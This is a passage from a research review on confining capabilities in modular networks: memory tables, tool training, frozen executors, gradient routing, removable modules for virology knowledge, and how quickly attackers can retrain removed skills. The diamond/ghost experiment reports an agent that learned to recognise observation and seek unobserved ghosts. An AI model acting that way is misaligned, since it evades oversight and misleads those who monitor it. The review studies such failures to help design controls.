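Cheng and colleagues compared two networks with 26.7 billion parameters each and the same amount of computation per token. One used all its spare parameters for specialized subnetworks called experts, while the other had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The network with the table scored 55.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9% for the other network. Its gains on two tests of factual recall were smaller, from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA.

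Cheng and colleagues attribute this pattern to the table handling routine work that the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers for reasoning. They found that the early layers of the network with the table were closer to its final prediction than those of the network without it. Activity in its fifth layer was most similar to activity in roughly the twelfth layer of the other network.

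This shows that useful results are available earlier. But the fifth layer's activity already includes what the table added at the second, so the similarity doesn't show that the early layers had lost the ability to assemble phrases. Switching the table off tests this more directly. The network then kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The lowest figure was for TriviaQA, where the network with 26.7 billion parameters would get about 15% of answers right, compared with 48.8% for the network that never had a table.

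Cheng and colleagues caution that removing the table puts the network in a situation that never occurred in training. The reading scores suggest that the general disruption was mild, although it could be worse for the names and phrases that normally pass through the table. Training stored facts in the table, so finding them there is unsurprising. The result is good evidence that a network relies on the module best suited to a job when the two learn together from the start.

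DeepSeek made these measurements on its own design, but Cheng and colleagues released their code, so other groups can repeat the measurements. Later work on similar memories, such as *Lngram v2* (2026), cites the Engram paper, but citations alone don't show that its results have been replicated.

If the explanation is right, supplying one skill from outside may leave a module with more capacity to learn others, including planning and other skills that its designers want to keep out. Another comparison used two networks that predicted text equally well. When several items were hidden in a long text, the network with the table found 97.0% of them and the other found 84.2%. Cheng and colleagues say the table had freed the network's attention for such tasks.

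### Taking a tool away after training

The simplest way to test what an agent has learned for itself is to remove its tools. *EvoTER* (2026) describes a robot agent that completed 92% of its tasks with all its tools, 50% without its perception tools, and 40% without its planning tools. The agent clearly depends on its planning tools, but the drop doesn't show that they kept it from learning to plan, because it might have been just as bad at planning if it had never had them.

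A tool can also change a model's answers when the model doesn't use it. According to *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), language models with access to an unnecessary tool answered some questions worse even when they didn't call it. A fair test therefore has to compare two models that differ only in whether they had the tool during training, and it can't mention the tool to either model.

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison. They used reinforcement learning to train two vision-language models to answer questions about detailed photographs. The models could use a tool that crops and enlarges part of a photograph, but they didn't have to, because the reward depended only on the final answer.

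| Model | Accuracy without the tool, trained with it | Accuracy without the tool, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.1% | 67.8% |

Access to the tool during training made almost no difference to what the models could do without it. Ma and colleagues also measured the gap between accuracy with and without the tool throughout training. More than 70% of the total change in performance was improvement that the models also showed without the tool. Training mostly taught them to avoid errors caused by the tool, for instance by making fewer calls that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

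The models also often failed to use the tool when it would have helped. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong before and after training, with and without the tool. The model hadn't called the tool in 271 of these cases. The researchers sampled 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. In most of the cases where it did call the tool, it enlarged the wrong part of the picture. A model that uses a tool this unreliably still has nearly the full incentive to see well without it.

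Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, found signs that training with a tool can strengthen a model's internal skill. They too trained matching models with and without tools, four times each. They then looked at questions that the original model got wrong on its own but could answer when given a tool's output. At one point in training, 19% of these questions could be answered unaided by the model trained with tools but not by the model trained without them. The figure later fell to 14%.

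This measure counts only the questions on which the model trained with the tool did better. If the other model did better on just as many, the two would be equally good overall, which is what Ma and colleagues found. So the 19% shows that the models learned different things, but not necessarily that tool training added more than it displaced.

The 19% figure applies only to questions where the model's own input contained the answer. Vision-language models often receive a reduced version of a photograph, while the tool works on the original. Cui and colleagues ran the tool on the reduced version to see whether it still gave the right answer. For questions where the tool failed, the figure stayed at about 2%. When they gave the model sharper images for these questions, it learned to answer them nearly as often as the others.

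A model can't learn to do without a tool if only the tool has the necessary information. Designers could use this limit to keep a capability out of a module. For example, if the planner has a map and the perception module never receives it or anything that reveals the same layout, the perception module can't learn to find paths through the mapped area, however strongly training rewards that.

Two other results suggest that tools do little to weaken an existing skill. The agent in *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) used an enlarging tool early in training and later abandoned it. An agent that never had the tool reached 58.1% accuracy, 1.1% lower. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that training language models to use tools left their unaided scores on school mathematics nearly unchanged. The larger model scored 91.4% instead of 91.6%, and the smaller one scored 85.6% instead of 85.3%.

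All these models could already see or calculate before they got their tools, so the experiments show that a tool doesn't quickly erode an existing skill or stop it from improving. The experiments didn't include models that had the tool before the skill, as Zhao and colleagues' models did with facts.

### Training a planner with a frozen executor

Designers can also protect a module by not training it. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system of four modules that all start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The planner reads the question and a shared record of the work so far, sets the next sub-goal and picks a tool, which the executor then runs. These steps repeat until the verifier decides that the record contains enough to answer the question, and then the generator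 writes the answer.

Only the planner learns. It tries each question several times, and every decision in an attempt receives the same reward, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for that question more likely.

This training raised average accuracy across six benchmarks by 17.2 points. Replacing the planner with GPT-4o, a much larger model, raised it by only 5.8 points, and training the planner to copy GPT-4o's decisions lowered it by 19.0. The planner trained inside the system had adapted to the particular modules around it, as the learned parts of Karkus and colleagues' robots did.

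AgentFlow also beat single models that learn planning and tool use together. But this is weak evidence that separate training is better, because the systems differ in other ways too. On search questions, AgentFlow scored 47.2% before any training and 57.3% afterwards, while the best score among trained single models was 39.0%. In mathematics, it scored 31.7% before training, below the best single model's 37.0%, and 51.5% afterwards. A direct test would compare AgentFlow with a version that trains both the planner and the executor.

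In a single model, as Sang and colleagues define it, the agent's policy is the model's policy. Such a model can't have a misplaced capability in the sense used here, because it isn't divided into modules.

Freezing the executor stops it from learning to plan, but doesn't remove the planning ability it already had as a general language model. The reward could also train the planner to solve the problem itself and write the solution into a sub-goal, much as Gou and colleagues' captioner did in its captions. Engineers would have to read the sub-goals to find out whether the planner was doing this.

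### When an outside source displaces a skill

Suppose an outside source gives the right answer in a share $r$ of training examples, and the network copies it whenever it can. In the remaining examples, the network has to produce the answer itself and does so with probability $m$. Its average loss is then

$$-(1-r)\log m$$

Raising $m$ reduces this loss at the rate $(1-r)/m$. A source that works 90% of the time removes 90% of the incentive to learn the skill, and only a perfect source removes all of it. To displace a skill, a source therefore has to be reliable and the model has to know how to use it, and the enlarging tool met neither condition.

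The source must also take little effort to use. Otherwise there is still some incentive to learn the skill, as there was in the two-door example, where searching took effort. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, writing a query was easier for the model than remembering the fact.

The external memory or tool also has to be available from the start of training. If a network already has a skill, adding a tool that makes the skill unnecessary doesn't create a gradient that removes it. The skill would fade only if training reused its parameters for something else, and there was little sign of that in the short training runs of the tool experiments.

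Finally, training must not reward the network for reproducing what the source supplies. Zhao and colleagues compared training with and without the inserted values in the loss. The model quickly learned to predict the values when the loss included them, but its predictions stayed poor when the loss left them out. This difference is partly inevitable, since the second model was never trained to write a value at that point. Still, this is the only one of these conditions that any of the experiments varied by itself. The evidence for the others comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways.

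Cui and colleagues deliberately broke this last condition. As training goes on, their method withholds the tool more and more often and has the model predict the tool's output instead. The real tool still runs, but its output is hidden from the model, which earns extra reward when its prediction matches. They report that the finished model outperforms most models that use tools and runs 3.6 times faster than it does with the tools switched on. Training a network on the results of tree search has a similar effect.

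### From facts to planning

A planner could in principle meet all these conditions if a robot's designers supplied a reliable one from the start of training and never scored any other module on predicting the planner's choices. But planning differs from factual memory in ways that make it harder to displace.

A model has to learn each fact separately. If a text mentions a birth date ten times and the model reads the text eight times, it sees the date 80 times. If the lookup is missing in 1% of cases, the model sees the date without help less than once on average, which is too little to learn it reliably. Planning, however, is one procedure that works in many situations. If a robot trains on a million situations and its planner fails in 1% of them, training rewards the same skill in 10,000 situations. A planner may therefore have to be far more reliable than a database to keep the model from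 learning the skill itself.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction. They move specific facts into the database because such facts are useful in few contexts, and leave general knowledge in the parameters because it applies in many. By that standard, planning belongs in the parameters.

A planner is also harder to query than a memory. A query about Napoleon's birth date needs only a name and a relation, both already in the sentence, while a query to a planner needs a goal, a description of the surroundings and often a choice of which options to consider. A module that chooses those options well has already done some of the planning.

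The result is also harder to measure for planning than for stored facts. If a model still gives a correct birth date after researchers remove its database, it has usually stored the date. But a robot that still takes a good route without its planner may only be repeating habits, so researchers would need probes and interventions like those used on the Sokoban networks to tell whether it is planning.

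## Confining a capability to a removable module

If designers can't stop a network from learning a skill, they can still try to control which parameters learn it. Gradient routing does this by limiting which parameters each training example may update, based on the type of data. If biology texts update only one group of parameters, that group should end up holding the network's knowledge of biology. Designers can then remove that knowledge by setting those parameters to zero.

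Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, define the method as a change to backpropagation. To find how the loss $L$ depends on the output of some part $v$ of a network, backpropagation adds up contributions from the parts $u$ that use that output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight $\alpha$, which the designers choose for each example $z_i$:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

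A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, while a weight of 0 acts as a stop-gradient for that example only. The weights affect only the error signal, so the network's prediction stays the same.

### One training step

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's answer to a virology question is the sum of two parameters, $c$ in the general part of the network and $m$ in a removable module. The right answer is 1, both parameters start at 0, and each training step moves a parameter by a tenth of the remaining error. If the training example has a virology label, routing blocks the update to $c$, so $m$ rises to 0.1 and $c$ stays at 0. If the training example has no label, both parameters rise to 0.1.

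Suppose labelled examples have already raised $m$ to 0.9 before any unlabelled ones arrive. The remaining error is 0.1, so the first unlabelled example moves each parameter by 0.01. However many more follow, $c$ rises no further than 0.05, because the two parameters each close half of the gap. Deleting the module then leaves an answer of 0.05, compared with 0.5 after training on unlabelled examples alone.

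The module learns something from labelled examples that also reduces the error on related unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It requires the module to be active when the network processes the unlabelled examples. They did not find it in DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own expert module and uses only one expert at a time.

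Their experiments suggest that absorption can extend well beyond the labels. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed the learning of a single word, "California", to one number in the activity of 13 layers. That number also became associated with words they hadn't routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", and raising it made the model write about California.

In a larger model, the researchers routed 20 virology-related words and word pieces to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text and 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then trained it on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. The loss ended up 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on biology. The neurons therefore held more biology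 than general knowledge, but they had clearly supported other capabilities too.

### Training the network to do without the module

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking. In the original method, blocking the signal at one point also changes the gradients for earlier parts of the network, and the target texts can still alter some general parameters. The variant calculates all the gradients for target texts normally, then sets the general parameters' gradients to zero. It also switches the removable part off for some ordinary examples.

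| Training example | Removable part during prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | On | Removable part only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both parts |
| Labelled as ordinary | Off | General part only |

The examples in the last row teach the network to handle ordinary text without the removable part, so deleting it later does less damage.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. They compared it with two models trained on filtered text. One filter excluded articles classified as biology, and a stricter one also excluded medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model with its biology part removed predicted biology text worse than either filtered model at any given level of performance on other topics. Their method needed about 5–6% more computation to reach the same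 general performance.

### A core with four switches

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities, but a developer might want to give a vetted laboratory a model with virology knowledge and everybody else a model without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that provides both from a single training run.

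Most layers of a language model contain a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Roland and colleagues keep this block as an always-active core, $E_1$, and add four smaller modules, $E_2$ to $E_5$. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the block, its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{5} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The network doesn't learn when to use a module. Data labels set the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards.

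In the main experiment, a batch of virology text uses both the core and the virology module. The batch always updates the module but updates the core only half the time. A batch of general text always uses and updates the core, and one time in five it also uses and updates a randomly chosen module.

This routing is designed so that a module can always build on the core's general knowledge, while the core mostly learns to work without the modules. DEMix has no shared core, so each expert has to learn basic language from its own data, which works badly for subjects with little text.

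Roland and colleagues tested these choices on small models trained on children's stories. They measured performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the same text equally well, so a ratio of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. When stories on the separated topics never updated the core, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics but only 0.88 for retained ones. Always updating the core with those stories raised the ratio for retained topics to 1.04, but also raised it for removed topics to 0.89. Letting the stories partly update the core is a compromise between teaching the topic well and being able to remove it.

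The random switching is also a compromise. Without it, the ratio for general stories was 0.98 with the modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never processed such stories. When a module was always on for general stories during training, the core came to depend on it, and the ratio with the modules off fell to 0.79.

Two of the methods in the story results below train a shared model on general stories and then specialize it. One makes a full copy of the model for each topic. The other keeps the shared model fixed and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter.

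| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core with removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models, filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Shared model, full copy per topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Shared model, adapter per topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
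| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Much of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary storytelling, which it can learn from other stories, so a ratio of 0.77 for a removed topic doesn't mean that three quarters of the topic is still there. The filtered models, which never saw the removed topics, scored about the same. In one example, the researchers gave the model the start of a story in which a strange whirring sound wakes a man called Samuel. In the model's continuation, he found a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

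The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model that had never trained on it. Switching on the virology module raised the ratio for virology to about 0.98, while the ratio for general text stayed at about 1.

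Four modules that can each be turned on or off allow 16 combinations. Turning on all four didn't reduce performance on virology, even though training had never used them all together. Filtering would need a separate training run for every combination, and the five combinations that Roland and colleagues compared took five times as much training as a single model. Making a full copy of the model for each user group avoids the extra training, but the developer then has to store and run every copy.

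Adapters avoid that problem too. They performed about as well as the modules when the labels were complete, although their performance generally dropped when several were active at once. A developer with good labels, whose users each need only one extra subject, would have little reason to prefer the modules.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The modular method and filtering removed nearly the same share of a subject at each size, and both became more effective as models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, performance on the retained subject was unexpectedly high, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches.

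All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. Anthropic collaborated on the research but hasn't used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Missing labels

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because the whole network trains on every text the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues measured how much gradient masking reduces this problem. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, and hid the labels on some of the Spanish text.

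With 20% of the labels hidden, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the module was removed, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. This percentage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the labels hidden. Shilov and colleagues call this leakage, meaning knowledge stored in the wrong parameters rather than extra information in a module's output. Larger models leaked less, though the largest was still tiny by current standards.

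In a direct test for absorption, unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the Spanish part of the network. But the general part received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why that part learned so little Spanish.

Roland and colleagues hid half the labels when training a model with 400 million parameters. Unlabelled text switched on and updated every module. After removal, the average ratio across the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. This is a large advantage, but the researchers had to make the modules much smaller to achieve it, and general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 instead of 0.99. They tested only the version with every module off, so the experiment doesn't show how well the modules worked when on.

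Hiding labels evenly across the data is also a milder test than many real labelling errors. A classifier might miss a whole branch of virology, leaving no labelled examples to start absorption there. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in this respect because it used an existing classifier that gave each article a single topic, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. The masked model learned more about these neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did, but less biology than the model with the weaker filter.

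### How quickly a removed skill returns

Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on a mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. The masked model took 350 steps, which included 92 million biology tokens. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, and the model with the weaker filter took 325. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone unlearning, which corrupts its internal representations of the subject, took 50 steps.

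The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens. The masked model needed roughly two thirds of that amount to catch up, while the unlearned model needed a tenth. Some of the masked model's slowness may reflect slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with weakly filtered models whose training was stopped early at the same level of general performance, the recovery curves converged in the later stages.

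Roland and colleagues gave their imagined attacker far less data, about half a million tokens per subject in the realistic experiment. Retraining mostly reversed the unlearning but had much less effect on the models with removed modules, which were about as resistant as filtered ones. The experiment with children's stories gave the same result, as the last column of the table shows.

Removing a module therefore has nearly the same effect as never having taught the network the subject, but the network can still learn it later. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply the missing information in a prompt. If a robot keeps learning after deployment and its task still rewards the removed skill, its remaining parameters could start relearning that skill from ordinary experience, even if no attacker retrains the robot.

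### Storing each source separately

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) confine knowledge without blocking any gradients. Their model has a shared backbone, which is always active, and a pool of extra neurons called sinks. Each source of text activates its own small selection of sinks. In their main experiment, they trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and a random-number generator used each article's title to select 100 of those sinks.

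Training on a fact found in only one article initially changes both the backbone and that article's sinks. Every other article also updates the backbone, which interferes with the fact, but far fewer articles update any particular sink, so the sinks learn the fact first. Once they have, the error disappears, training no longer pushes the backbone to learn the fact, and later updates erode any trace of it there. Facts that appear in many articles keep being reinforced, so they accumulate in the backbone.

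Engineers remove an article by activating the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. In one test, the model then lost most facts found only in the removed article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. In a separate test, engineers removed the Harry Potter books this way, and the removal withstood retraining that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

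Ghosal and colleagues don't need a classifier, because they know where each text came from. But removing one source doesn't remove facts that other sources repeat. Removing one source is enough for a publisher withdrawing an article, but not for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous fact no matter which sources contain it.

Roland and colleagues discuss this method but don't test it against theirs. They argue that restricting how training updates the shared parameters should isolate a capability better. Their experiment with the stories supports this for broad topics, since removal was less effective when topic texts always updated the core. But the modules in that experiment differ from sinks in size and number, so the experiment isn't a fair test of sinks.

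### Why planning is harder to confine

All these methods require designers to decide which examples teach the skill. This is easier for knowledge of viruses, because articles about them are easy to recognize and a model can handle most other text without that knowledge. It is harder for planning, which helps with almost every task a robot performs and has no separate body of data.

The amount of data that must be routed is enough to make routing difficult. The separated subjects made up 1% of the training text in Roland and colleagues' realistic experiment and 3.7% of the Wikipedia text Shilov and colleagues used. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, stories that mentioned forests or trees made up 20%, and performance on other stories fell in proportion to the amount of text routed. If planning helps in 90% of a robot's training examples and only the planner may learn from these,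 the perception module can learn to see from only the remaining 10%.

A single training example also trains several skills at once. A label on the whole example can't show whether perception or the planner should learn from a failure, which is the credit assignment problem. Designers could instead block planning error from reaching perception in every example, but that is an ordinary stop-gradient.

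Switching a module off during training can also teach the rest of the system the capability that the module was meant to contain. Shilov and colleagues switch modules off for some ordinary text, and Roland and colleagues run four fifths of their general batches with the core alone. This works for virology because general text rarely requires knowledge of virology. If designers switched off a planning module in the same way, the rest of the system would have to choose routes without it, and training would reward the core for learning to plan.

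Absorption could avoid some of these difficulties. Designers could route a set of obvious planning problems, such as mazes, to the planner and keep it active for all other tasks. If the planner already chose good routes in those other tasks, the remaining error would do little to train the perception module to plan. An outside memory can displace learning in the same way, under the same conditions.

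Gradient routing directs where a system stores what it learns, but it doesn't necessarily remove the reward for learning the skill elsewhere. In the two-door example, path-finding in the perception module would still improve the score, whichever gradients the designers block, so engineers who keep the best-scoring of several versions may still select a perception module that plans.

Cloud and colleagues think routing could still help when capabilities overlap, because it might confine a smaller part of a skill than filtering can. Anthropic is more cautious, as are Roland and colleagues. Both say some dual-use capabilities may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

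Engineers could instead look for a natural boundary after training. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could split trained classifiers into smaller parts without changing the classifiers' answers on borderline inputs. Language models mostly passed, but vision models often failed. The parts handled different classes of input, so the test isn't direct evidence about planning, but it suggests that designers of perception networks can't count on finding clean divisions after training.

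### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues also tried to confine goal-directed behaviour. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid could reach either a diamond, which the designers wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. In some episodes, the training procedure recorded which one the agent had reached. In the rest, it recorded only that the agent had reached one of them. The agent's input showed which squares were under observation.

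The agent had two expert modules and a gate that mixed their outputs. When it reached a diamond in an observed episode, only the diamond expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that expert. When it reached a ghost in an observed episode, the ghost expert and the gate were updated in the same way. Unobserved episodes updated both experts and the gate. After training, the researchers steered the agent by using only the diamond expert.

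Routing worked reasonably well even with only 1% of the squares observed. At 5%, the steered agent did about as well as agents trained by ordinary methods with six times as much observation. An agent trained with a penalty for observed ghosts learned to avoid those ghosts and seek out nearby unobserved ones. It had learned from the penalty to recognize observation, whereas routing used the same limited information to separate the two behaviours.

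This is evidence that absorption can work for behaviour as well as facts. But the experiment separated two goals and did not isolate the skill of reaching them. Both experts received the full state of the grid and could learn to navigate, so removing the ghost expert didn't remove navigation. The designers could also label the goals by where an episode ended, but no equally simple event marks the use of planning. Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and note that the method works only if the agent behaves coherently after engineers remove a module, which won't always happen.

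### Robot skills with permissions

Removable modules control different things from the skill packages that engineers install on robots, though the two can look similar. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with one permanent agent, which keeps the memory, world model and planner. Installable packages add skills, such as ways to grasp an object. Each package lists its skills, the models and tools they use, the permissions they need, and the other software they depend on. Engineers can add or remove packages while the robot is running.

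A separate software layer checks every action against safety and access rules before the action reaches the motors. In simulated tests with a robot arm, this layer blocked all invalid actions. Qin and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, since the rules define which actions are invalid.

These permissions control the use of a skill but not where a network learns it. Removing a grasping package deletes the skill it supplied, but as with any tool, a network in the permanent agent keeps whatever it learned while using the package. The permission layer could still block the resulting movements if its rules cover them.
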